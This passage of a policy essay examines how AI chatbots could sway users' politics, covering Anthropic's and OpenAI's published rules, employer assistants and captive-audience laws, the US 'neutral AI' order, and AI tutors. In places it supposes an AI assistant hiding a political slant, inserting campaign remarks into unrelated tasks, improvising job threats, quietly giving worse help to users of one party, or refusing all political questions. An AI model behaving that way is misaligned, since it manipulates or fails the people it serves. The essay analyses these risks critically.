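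The doctrine can only guide such a norm, which should govern the adviser's conduct. A court cannot return a vote as it can return money, and the secret ballot prevents it from finding out how the person voted. The ruling on the imams' letter in Tower Hamlets also shows why judges should not decide which votes call for explanation.

*Etridge* also dealt with a third party, the bank, which got the security although it was the husband who had influence over his wife. The Lords held that the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure the wife understands the risk, usually by getting confirmation from a solicitor who has met her without her husband. A provider that sells a model to the clerk's employer is in a somewhat similar position. It profits from a relationship in which someone else has the power, and it can make safeguards a condition of the sale. Anthropic's policy already binds both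 the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use their products, and it has extra rules for consumer chatbots and products for minors.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in writing

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. By default, Claude should discuss the arguments on a subject like abortion but withhold its own opinion, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

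Under the rules on manipulation, Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. One warning sign of manipulation is that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing its influence, or that the person would be upset to discover it. The hidden arguments for and against basic income in the eight-week experiment would probably fail that test, since the researchers used software to delete mentions that seemed forced.

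Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. They also think people can reasonably depend on an AI for information, as they do on a good doctor, if their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. That condition is hard to meet in politics, because voters seldom find out whether an adviser was right.

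Deployers can change many of these defaults, so the clerk's protection depends on what her employer asks for. Her employer may instruct Claude to decline questions about ballot measures, but not to give her false figures. If Claude declines, it should tell her that it cannot help, so that she can ask elsewhere.

An instruction to present only the case against a higher minimum wage is harder to judge. Deployers may turn off the default of giving balanced answers, and the document's example is a debate-practice app whose users know they are getting one side. But Claude is also supposed to avoid false impressions created through "selective emphasis". The most natural reading is that the firm could openly offer a one-sided assistant but could not present it as neutral. The document does not discuss employers that campaign to their own staff, so a model might interpret the rules differently.

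OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The new version reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

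OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective about politics by default, and not to steer users by hiding relevant facts or viewpoints. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promised never to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise its objectivity. That promise covers OpenAI's own product. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that developers and users could override most of the guidelines in an earlier version.

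OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set what the company calls red lines, which could not be overridden. These ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. The *Model Spec* also instructed the model to support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the new version.

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the new Spec, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

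### Being at another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to worry about a provider that has never slanted its chatbot. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. Pettit calls the power to interfere in someone's choices at will "domination", and he counts manipulation as interference. On his view, the Welsh landowner J. S. Harford dominated his tenants if he could have evicted them over their votes, even though thirteen of the fourteen voted Liberal and he evicted none for it. A company likewise dominates its users to some extent if it could slant its chatbot without their noticing or being able to object.

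A written promise makes interference less likely, but the company can still change the promise. Mowshowitz complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not specify who may amend the document or who has to approve a change. Anthropic's rules for customers show how quickly a policy can change. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version on 8 October that took effect five weeks later. The new version put the rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites in one section. It also ended a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new rules may well be better, and Anthropic says it took account of customers' feedback, but its customers had no power to stop the change.

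Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the probability of interference is what matters. They argue that a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away little freedom. This objection is weaker when a slant would be hard to see, because users then have little evidence for judging how probable interference is.

Another difficulty is that Pettit's idea also seems to cover newspaper owners, who can slant what people read. Chatbots differ from newspapers in degree, because a chatbot's answers are private and vary from person to person, while every reader of a newspaper gets the same page and rivals can criticise it.

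Pettit proposes making the weaker party less dependent, or putting checks on the stronger party that it cannot remove. He has defended a basic income partly because a worker who can afford to quit does not have to please an employer. Being able to switch chatbots protects consumers in a similar way, but it doesn't help a clerk or pupil who has to use the one they are given.

### Refusing to discuss politics

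Some of the norms that follow already appear in the companies' documents, and others adapt the old laws. The simplest norm is for the system to decline all political questions. This would prevent most overt persuasion and most deference, since people would have no answer to defer to, but it would not prevent surveillance, because the clerk's question would still be in the log.

Refusal also withholds help, most of all from people with few other sources of information, such as voters facing an obscure judicial race. Askell and colleagues warn Claude not to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. An employer might even prefer that the AI refuse, if learning more about the minimum wage would make workers more likely to vote for it.

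Those who favor refusing political questions could limit the refusal to recommendations. The system would explain what a measure does and what each side argues, but decline to pick a side. Users would still get most of the benefit, since people who ask about politics want an explanation far more often than a recommendation. Complete refusal makes more sense for a narrow tool, such as a program that only checks invoices, because its users can easily ask elsewhere.

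### Answering evenly and never raising the subject

Under this norm, the system gives a balanced answer when someone asks about politics and otherwise doesn't bring up the subject. Not raising politics unprompted blocks stealth persuasion, which depends on the chatbot introducing a subject the user didn't. Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what people ask it to do.

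A strict ban on bringing up politics would sometimes be unhelpful. If the clerk is drafting next year's wage budget, she needs to know that a ballot measure could change the minimum wage in January. The assistant can tell her about the measure, including the date and the proposed wage, without arguing for or against it.

Some answers are more slanted than others, even though none is neutral to everyone. A model that writes a full essay for one side and one sentence for the other has failed by almost any standard, and people from both sides can say whether an answer represents them fairly. Many people still doubt that an even answer is possible, because somebody has to choose the words, the sources and which views count as sides. Askell and colleagues admit that their own approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and aim for judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable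 with.

Balance can also mislead when the facts are settled. Most academic economists reject the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, so giving each side equal space would leave a reader worse informed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum discussion of the spec's first version, calls OpenAI's both-sides approach crude and suggests making models more aware of the difference between facts and values.

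Separating facts from values helps with questions about the minimum wage. The current rate is a fact. How many jobs a particular increase would eliminate is an empirical question, but economists disagree about it, so the system should give the range of estimates. Whether higher pay for some workers justifies the loss depends on values, so the system should present both sides. Anthropic's rules similarly ask for factual accuracy throughout and for several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". People will still argue about which facts are settled, and a provider that gets this wrong will mislead everyone who asks.

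### Keeping opinions back

A model can explain both sides and still state a preference. Withholding that preference prevents the simplest kind of deference, because in experiments by Jones and colleagues, a single line naming an answer, without any reasons, changed some people's minds. Scale is another reason for restraint, since a doctor who tells every patient how to vote reaches a few thousand people, while a provider could reach millions with the same recommendation.

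Withholding political views may hide a model's bias instead of removing it. People can discount what they read in a newspaper that openly supports a party, but a model presented as having no view may still favor one side in the facts it includes. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people about bias makes them harder to persuade.

The provider can give that warning without having the model recommend anything. If tests show that a model leans left on immigration or right on taxes, the provider can publish the result and show it to users who ask about those subjects. Testing is more reliable than asking the model for its opinion, which may not match how it behaves.

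### Disclosing who set the political instructions

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company publishes the constitution partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. The clerk likewise needs to know which behaviours her employer's instructions call for. Under the current rules, a firm can keep its system prompt confidential. If she asks, Claude should admit that the prompt exists but need not reveal its contents.

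A stronger norm would require that she be told, without having to ask, what instructions about politics her employer has added. This would make a hidden slant much harder to maintain and help her judge whether an odd answer was a mistake or a policy. It would also address the constitution's warning sign, because an employer that is embarrassed to disclose an instruction probably should not give it.

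Firms can legitimately keep prompts private, since they may contain trade secrets or security rules. But they could disclose only the political part, which is unlikely to contain either. A more serious problem is that people ignore notices. A line in the staff handbook would achieve little, so the notice should appear next to the answer it affects. Even there, it would protect people only partly. Most of the persuasive effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment remained after the strongest warning, and a notice would not make the clerk less dependent on her job.

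### Never using a needed benefit as a lever

A system should not make its help, a grade, a price or a friendly tone depend on the user's politics. This norm against coercion is the closest to the old laws against threatening a voter's wages, and it applies whether or not the political message is true. Anthropic's default rules already forbid Claude from threatening users or exploiting their emotions against their own interests, even if a deployer asks it to.

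Deciding what counts is difficult. A party's campaign app may reasonably serve only the party's volunteers, and Maryland's law on captive audience meetings exempts political organisations. A similar exemption would work here if people knew the organisation's purpose when they joined.

An AI system can also reduce a benefit without threatening anyone. For example, a model might write slightly worse cover letters for people who have mentioned supporting one party. No single user could detect this, but testers could by sending the same request from invented users who differ only in their politics.

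The norm must also apply to the people who run the system. A polite assistant does not protect the clerk if her manager reads the log and fires her.

### Pointing to independent sources

Sending users to outside sources makes them less dependent on an AI system for information, much as a solicitor's advice can rebut a claim of undue influence. ChatGPT now shows American users voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. A banner on Claude.ai links to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs. A mistake by Democracy Works could therefore reach users of both chatbots.

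These services cover voting procedures and election results, but they don't help people decide which way to vote, where advice is hardest to check. For that decision, a system usually picks its own sources, which may be poor. In *Etridge*, the solicitor had to meet the wife without her husband present. A link chosen by an assistant that her employer has configured gives the clerk much less independence than that.

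The remedy is for someone other than the deployer to choose the sources in advance. California's official voter guide, for instance, prints arguments for and against each ballot measure, written by supporters and opponents. An assistant could quote both arguments in its answer, since many users will not open a link. It could also suggest that users talk to someone who disagrees with them, which may help more than another document.

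### Allowing outside audits

An audit can find a slant that no single user could see, whether it comes from training or from a deployer's prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic was working with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political conversations and other questions of free expression. Reviewers a company invites are useful, but they are not the kind of check Pettit has in mind, because the company can stop inviting them.

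Auditors may disagree about what counts as fair, as the two AI graders in Anthropic's tests did. They can deal with this by publishing the answers as well as the scores, so that readers can judge for themselves.

Privacy is a harder problem, because an auditor who reads the clerk's conversations to protect her also learns what she asked. Auditors can avoid this by setting up accounts for invented employees and using them to question the firm's assistant with its actual prompt. The accounts would have to look ordinary, or the firm could arrange for them to receive better answers than its staff do. These tests would also cover the private versions that the providers' published scores leave out.

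### Speech rights

Providers and deployers can object that a law imposing any of these norms would interfere with their own freedom of speech, which is a serious objection in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A provider could argue that training a model resembles editing a newspaper, and that a legal duty to be balanced would be just as unconstitutional. It is unsettled whether courts will accept the comparison. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company behind the app Character.AI.

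The objection is much weaker against some norms than others. A ban on dismissing the clerk for her opinions restricts how her employer treats her, not what it may say. American courts are more willing to let the state require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, so a duty to reveal who wrote an assistant's political instructions is more likely to be upheld than a duty to be balanced.

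This problem does not arise when a company adopts a norm voluntarily or a provider makes it a condition of using its model. The insurance firm could still campaign against the minimum wage on its website, in advertisements and in letters to its staff. It would only have to stop presenting its campaign as the neutral answer of an assistant the clerk is required to use.

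## AI assistants at work

An insurance firm could campaign against a minimum wage measure through the AI assistant that its clerks have to use. Legislators wrote the laws on political pressure at work with pay envelopes, placards and meetings in mind. No court appears to have applied these laws to an AI assistant, so whether they would cover this depends on how well their wording fits software.

The retaliation laws fit best because they cover what an employer does to a worker, regardless of how it sent its message. The firm would break the law in nearly every state if it fired the clerk for how she voted, however it found out. Washington State also bars employers from discriminating against workers over political matters more generally, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. But none of these laws restricts the message itself, so to challenge that, the clerk would have to rely on the rules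 on voter intimidation and captive audiences.

| What the assistant does | New York's law on intimidating voters | Captive audience laws | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that jobs depend on the measure | Bans a threat, but probably not a forecast | Protect a clerk who refuses to read it | Whether the firm answers for a threat that the model improvised |
| Gives the firm's view when asked | Probably does not apply | Probably do not apply | Whether using a compulsory assistant can count as voluntary |
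| Adds the firm's view to unrelated tasks | Probably does not apply without a threat | May apply | Whether a political sentence in a work reply is a communication of its own |

### A warning about jobs

In 2018, voters in Washington, D.C. considered raising the minimum wage for tipped workers from $3.33 an hour to the standard minimum of $12.50. The Economic Policy Institute reports that some restaurants gave staff weekly newsletters opposing the measure and told them how to vote, while others held meetings during working hours to warn staff that it would harm them. An insurance firm whose clerks use an AI assistant could show them a similar warning whenever they opened it.

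New York's rule on handbills and placards would not apply to a threat in a chat window. A prosecutor could compare a payslip that the assistant displays to one of the law's "pay envelopes", but courts usually read criminal laws narrowly. The general ban on threats does apply to chat. In the text that the New York State Senate publishes, it covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" threatens a loss to influence a vote, including a vote on a ballot measure.

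Unlike a placard, a language model writes its own sentences, so it can make a threat that the firm using it did not write. If a firm instructs its assistant to mention that a ballot measure would hurt the business, the assistant might tell a worried clerk that she could lose her job. New York's law covers threats made "in order to induce or compel" a vote, so the firm could argue that it never intended a threat.

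Captive audience laws would protect the clerk if she refused to read the warning. The wording of the Washington State Legislature's *Required religious or political meetings* fits software best. Under this 2024 law, an employer may not punish a worker for refusing to "view communications, including electronic communications" whose primary purpose is to convey the employer's political opinions. New York's ban, which began as the New York State Assembly's *NY A06604*, is almost identical but does not mention electronic communications.

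These laws let the firm show the warning as long as it does not punish anyone for closing it. The assistant may record who closed it, which would give the firm a list of people who probably disagree.

### An answer the clerk asked for

Suppose the assistant gives the firm's view only when someone asks about the measure. Washington State allows an employer's political communications if taking part is "strictly voluntary", and a clerk who types a question has chosen to get an answer. She could object that she has to use the assistant and only wanted to know what the measure would do. The firm would probably win if the answer clearly identified the opinion as the firm's.

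If an AI assistant presented an employer's political opinion to a clerk as a neutral summary, she would not have chosen to hear from her employer. The law protects workers who refuse such messages, but she would not know she was receiving one.

New York's intimidation law also bans any "fraudulent device or contrivance" that interferes with the free exercise of the vote. A prosecutor could argue that a disguised campaign message is such a device. The argument would probably fail, because the law lists these devices in the same sentence as abduction and duress, and a clerk who has read a slanted summary can still vote as she likes.

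### A political remark in a spreadsheet task

The assistant might fix the clerk's spreadsheet and then add that a higher minimum wage would make the firm's costs harder to control. The reply's primary purpose is to fix the spreadsheet, but the added sentence has only a political purpose. If courts looked only at the whole reply, an employer could get around the law by attaching each political message to a piece of work. California's blocked law, which Tallman quotes, refers to "the purpose" of a communication instead of its primary purpose, but that wording also leaves unclear whether courts should consider the whole reply or the added sentence.

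The clerk would also find it hard to refuse to listen. Washington's legislators said they wanted to protect a worker who "chooses to perform their job duties instead of listening to the employer's speech". She cannot make that choice when the speech is part of the work. To avoid the speech, she would have to stop using the assistant, and the firm could then discipline her for not doing her job.

Captive audience laws may not survive long enough for a court to answer these questions. The ruling against California threatens Washington's law. In February, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's law because the business group behind it had not shown a serious threat of enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Captive Audience Law Dodges Preemption Challenge* (2026). The challengers appealed and filed their opening brief in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's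 *Connecticut Business and Industry Association v. Bartolomeo* (2026). That appeals court also covers New York.

### Employer speech before union elections

American law regulates what employers say before union elections more closely than what they say before political ones. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) makes the rules for union elections and can set aside a result if an employer breaks them. The NLRB's *Election-related content* summarises these rules.

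An employer may give its opinion of a union as long as it makes no threats or promises. It may also predict how unionising would affect the company, but the prediction must be based on objective fact and limited to "demonstrably probable consequences beyond your control". Under this standard, the owners of the Sanford Mills could have used their notices to publish their costs and their foreign competitors' prices, but they could not have presented their own decision to close the mill as an event outside their control. A firm whose assistant improvises forecasts would struggle to meet the standard, and could meet it more easily by giving the assistant fixed wording and figures.

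In the last 24 hours before a union election, an employer may not address a mass meeting of workers on company time or change how it hands out pay. It also may not keep a list of who has voted, as a cashier at Almaden did. Another rule covers forged documents that leave workers "unable to recognize election propaganda for what it is". A hidden slant in an AI assistant could have the same effect, although it is not a forged document.

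The NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* explains that the Board banned compulsory anti-union meetings in 2024 because it found that such meetings have a "reasonable tendency" to coerce workers. By that reasoning, an employer might not be able to excuse an improvised threat by saying it didn't intend one.

The National Labor Relations Board still allowed employers to hold anti-union meetings if they announced the subject in advance, let workers leave without penalty and did not record attendance, according to Fortune's *Amazon labor ruling outlaws mandatory anti-union meetings* (2024). An AI assistant that logs every conversation would fail the attendance condition. Board member Marvin Kaplan dissented, arguing that the ban on mandatory meetings violated the First Amendment.

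The Board may soon reverse the ban. Republicans gained a 3–1 majority on it in August 2026, and by tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper, reported in late September that the Board's general counsel planned to seek a reversal. The law firm Taft expects the Board to allow compulsory meetings again once it has a suitable case (*A New NLRB Majority*). The new majority's first reversal dealt with workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

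### Work apps and chatbots in union campaigns

Nobody appears to have documented an employer using a workplace AI assistant to argue against a union. The closest parallel is Amazon's campaign at a warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon sent workers anti-union emails, texts and notifications, often with a link to a website it had set up for the campaign. Some came through A to Z, the app Amazon uses to manage employees. Employers often package such messages with information workers need for their jobs, which makes the messages hard to ignore.

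Bessemer's workers rejected the union in 2021 and again in 2022, but this does not show that the notifications changed their minds. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 although the company campaigned hard there too. Reiber and colleagues drew on 142 documents about three union campaigns. They deliberately left out the employers' side, and one of the researchers had helped to organise a campaign they studied. Their evidence is good for identifying the methods employers used, but not for measuring how well they worked.

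Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Who's Got the Power*, call workers who must check workplace apps a "digital captive audience". They write for two advocacy groups that want stronger protection for workers. They cite a report that Amazon considered a staff chat app that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union" and "pay raise". An employer could get a similar result by telling an AI assistant to decline to discuss those subjects.

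They also cite surveys of union organisers, which found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of union elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021. Organisers may have missed some surveillance or suspected it where there was none. Critics cited in *Belaboring the Algorithm* say that employers who monitor workers this way, or appear to, may be breaking federal labour law if it makes people afraid to organise. The law could therefore help a clerk who asked her AI assistant about joining a union, but not one who asked about a ballot measure unrelated to working conditions.

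In 2023, two weeks after helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association voted to unionise, the charity told them that a chatbot would take over their jobs, according to one worker's account in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot* (2023). The Union Label and Service Trades Department, a labour organisation, says companies use chatbots that pose as workers online to argue against unions, but it names no employer.

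Companies may also try to influence what public chatbots tell workers. *AI Search*, by the consultancy Brunswick Group, advises employers to make sure they are credible and easy for AI systems to find before a labour dispute begins. This is ordinary public relations, but a worker who asks a chatbot about her employer may not realise how much of the answer comes from the employer's own material.

### The federal order on neutral AI

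A government that buys an AI assistant for its staff is both an employer and a deployer. The Hatch Act would probably prohibit US federal officials from using the assistant to campaign for a candidate, and Washington State's captive audience law covers the state government as well as private firms. Since July 2025, the federal government has also had rules about the political slant of the models it buys.

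President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means being accurate and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end it and charge the vendor for removing the system.

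In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. They must ask vendors for basic documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks. If they need more, they can ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired political prompts.

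Under the guidance, an agency can also ask a company that resells another developer's model what prompts, filters or extra training it has added. The government can therefore get the information that the insurance clerk lacks about her own assistant. But this information goes to the agency rather than to the staff who use the model, and the guidance does not require the agency to tell staff about any political instructions it has added itself.

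The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies have begun to carry it out, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, passes the requirements on to the department's buyers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a score that a model must reach, so agencies could apply them quite differently.

### Is the order itself political pressure?

The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and names no right-wing ideology. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged all American companies to reject it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship, because companies could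 lose contracts if their models don't match an agency's definition of neutrality.

Suppose a federal analyst asks an assistant why banks reject more loan applications from Black borrowers. An accurate summary of the research might mention unconscious bias or systemic racism, which the order lists as part of DEI. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid both concepts. If it sold the same model to everyone, the change would also affect people outside the government.

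There is little evidence yet that this has happened. Anthropic published its first even-handedness scores four months after the order, while the White House's AI adviser was accusing the company of pushing liberal ideas. But Roytburg notes that Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The pressure may have affected what Anthropic published more than how it trained its models.

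Supporters of the order can reply that any buyer may decide what to buy, and that taxpayers should not pay for a model with a hidden slant. The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold to others. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or test results. OMB's version of that principle also leaves out the order's reference to DEI.

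This is a good defence of the disclosure rules, which would be just as useful under a president of either party, but a weaker defence of an order that names one side's ideas as the danger. OMB's wording is milder, but the order still underlies it, so vendors have reason to worry more about complaints from one direction. A later president could keep the same contract terms and name a different ideology. A neutral rule would apply the same test to slants in both directions and leave out the examples.

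### What an employer should be free to tell its staff

Employers often know things about a policy that their workers would want to know before voting. An insurance firm, for example, knows how many of its staff earn close to the minimum wage, what an increase would cost and whether the firm plans to close an office. A clerk there will hear about the proposed increase from parties, unions and advertisers, but none of them knows as much about her job. If her employer said nothing, she might vote for the increase, lose her job because of it and wish someone had warned her. Her employer has an interest in the result, but she can allow for that as long as she knows who is speaking.

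This is a strong case for letting firms speak, but they can do so by email or at a voluntary meeting. Campaigning through the assistant mainly adds an appearance of neutrality and a record of how each clerk responded, neither of which helps the clerk judge the measure.

The best-supported norm is that an employer should not campaign through an assistant its workers have to use. If the clerk asks about the measure, the assistant should explain both sides. It can include the firm's position if it labels that position clearly and links to a statement signed by a named manager. Any forecast about jobs should use fixed wording and meet the standard for union elections. Managers should not be able to see who asked.

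A firm would lose little by following this norm, because hidden remarks barely changed opinions in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Open persuasion worked much better, so the norm should also cover political work that the firm assigns.

If the clerk's manager assigns her a leaflet against the measure, captive audience laws may not protect her, because most let employers require whatever is necessary for a worker's job. Someone hired to run the firm's public campaigns should expect such work, but a clerk hired to process insurance claims should be able to decline it without penalty.

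## AI tutors

The insurance clerk could, with some difficulty, find another job. A fourteen-year-old who asks his AI tutor whether immigration lowers wages would find it harder to stop using the tutor, because the law makes him attend school, his school chose the tutor, and his marks may depend on how he uses it. He also probably knows less about politics than the clerk does. The tutor has been right about algebra all term, which gives him a reason to believe it on other subjects. If its answer about immigration is slanted, he is unlikely to find that out at school.

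Human teachers have had the same advantages since school became compulsory. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy (2023) argues that a society should not force children to attend school and then use school to "win hearts and minds for a particular party". Two countries have turned that idea into rules that could also apply to software.

### The English law on partisan teaching

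Section 406 of England's Education Act 1996 (*Political indoctrination*, 2001) requires local authorities, governing bodies and headteachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views in the teaching of any subject". Under section 407, they must also take reasonable steps to present opposing views to pupils in a balanced way whenever political issues come up. The MP Julian Lewis traced these rules to 1986, when peers led by Baroness Cox amended an education bill.

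In 2007 a court ruled on whether schools could show Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which the government had sent them. According to New Law Journal, the government accepted that the film presented political views, so the dispute was about whether it was partisan and what balance required. The judge took "partisan" to mean one-sided, and let schools show the film as long as teachers also had notes explaining where it was one-sided or wrong.

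The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2025) applies the law to everyday teaching. A teacher can break the law by presenting a contested view as undisputed fact, even without telling anyone how to vote. Pupils should normally hear at least two significantly different views, but these need not get equal time. Teachers need not balance climate science with denials of it, but policies for dealing with climate change are a political issue. Teachers may share their own opinions, but the Department advises against it unless they are confident they can do so without promoting them.

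These duties bind schools, not their suppliers. Schools "remain responsible for what is said to their pupils" when they bring in an outside organisation, and the Department tells teachers to review materials thoroughly before using them. A teacher can do that with a film, but not with a tutor that writes a new answer for every pupil. The Department also thinks a teacher should stay in the room with an outside speaker, but nobody sits in on most conversations with a chatbot. The closest a school can come is to test the tutor beforehand on the political topics in the curriculum, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

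### The Beutelsbach consensus

Germany's best-known rules on political teaching came out of a 1976 conference in the town of Beutelsbach, where the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg brought together specialists who disagreed sharply about how to teach politics. Reinhardt (2016) recounts in *The Beutelsbach Consensus* that the minute-taker, Hans-Georg Wehling, titled his summary "Konsens à la Beutelsbach?" with a question mark because the outcome was then only a proposal for building a consensus. German civics teachers later came to accept it.

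The consensus has three principles. Teachers may not overwhelm pupils by catching them off guard, by whatever means, so that they adopt a desired opinion instead of forming their own. Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it. Later educators worried that the last principle encouraged selfishness, and Reinhardt prefers a version that adds a shared responsibility for society.

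According to Reinhardt, when a teacher should voice an opinion depends on the class. If pupils already disagree with each other, the teacher only has to moderate. If they all agree, or are bored, she has to supply the missing views, perhaps by arguing forcefully for one of them and explaining afterwards why she did so. A pupil alone with an AI tutor has no classmate to object, so the tutor always has to supply the missing views.

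The English and German rules both have critics. One, quoted by FE News, predicted that the English guidance would make schools so uncertain that they would avoid political issues. A company selling AI tutors to such schools has a similar incentive to make its product refuse to discuss those issues. In Germany, the far-right party AfD launched a website called Neutral Teachers to tell pupils and parents about teachers' duty of neutrality. Rojahn (2026), in *Neutrality in Education*, challenges the demand for neutrality and argues for relying on teachers' judgment instead. A party can use a neutrality rule to intimidate teachers it dislikes, and it could pressure a software company in the same way.

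### Whether a teacher should reveal her own view

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied whether teachers should share their opinions with students, in research with 1,001 American high school students between 2005 and 2009, according to Michigan Public (2015). The teachers split evenly on whether this was appropriate. Opponents feared that students would adopt the teacher's view, or pretend to in order to get a better grade. Supporters said that a teacher who explains how she reached an opinion shows students how to reason through a hard issue, and that admitting a bias is more respectful than hiding it.

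Hess and McAvoy report in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom* that 79% of students thought it was fine for teachers to share their views, although students objected to teachers who pushed or preached. About 77% did not expect to adopt the teacher's view themselves, but 41% suspected that other students would. The 23% who thought they might be swayed were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that classes moved towards their teacher's ideology.

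Students also overwhelmingly supported whatever their own teacher did, so their approval is a poor guide to which policy is better. Those whose teachers kept quiet about their opinions enjoyed having to "think more" for themselves. McAvoy concluded that a "culture of fairness" in the classroom mattered more than whether students knew the teacher's opinion (Education Week, 2015).

The arguments for teachers disclosing their opinions are weaker when the teacher is a program. A model's stated opinion is a product of its training and may change with next term's version. The model can demonstrate good reasoning without giving an opinion, by working through the case for each side. The honesty argument still applies, but the provider can address it by publishing its model's political leanings. The students who expected to be swayed resemble the pupils least able to check a tutor's answers.

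Withholding opinions does not prevent what Hess and McAvoy call "political seepage". In McAvoy's example, an economics teacher remarks during a lecture that all the indicators show the economy improved under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. Most indicators did improve from the depths of the 2009 recession, but the record is more mixed over a longer period or on inequality. The teacher probably thinks she has stated a fact, and many of her students will write it down as one. An AI tutor that never gives an opinion could make the same mistake in thousands of conversations at once.

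### How much teachers and textbooks change pupils' politics

Only 17% of American high school students called teachers "very influential" on their political beliefs in a survey covered by Education Week's *This Is How 'Woke' Schools Really Are* (2025). Family and social media ranked much higher. People often fail to notice what has influenced them, so the best evidence comes from studies that don't rely on self-reports.

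*Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) matched the transcripts of students at a large American state university with voter records. The share of sampled students who called themselves liberal rose from 61% to 69% during college. Liberal students chose more courses taught by Democrats, which makes it hard to tell whether the mostly Democratic faculty caused the rise. To separate the instructors' influence from the students' choices, the study compared students who took the same course in different years or sections, where the instructor's party happened to differ.

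Students with about three more Democratic instructors than average were 0.4 percentage points less likely to end up as Democrats, a difference that chance could explain. The data rule out an increase of more than 0.46 percentage points. Having more Democratic classmates made students slightly more likely to end up as Democrats. The students were adults at a selective university, so the result may not hold for fourteen-year-olds.

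China's government had more success with textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced a new high school politics curriculum, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had started high school just too early to get the new books. Those who had studied the new books trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. But their attitudes to the environment moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, and the books had no clear effect on political behaviour. Students may have given answers they thought were correct, although Cantoni and colleagues designed the survey not to resemble an exam.

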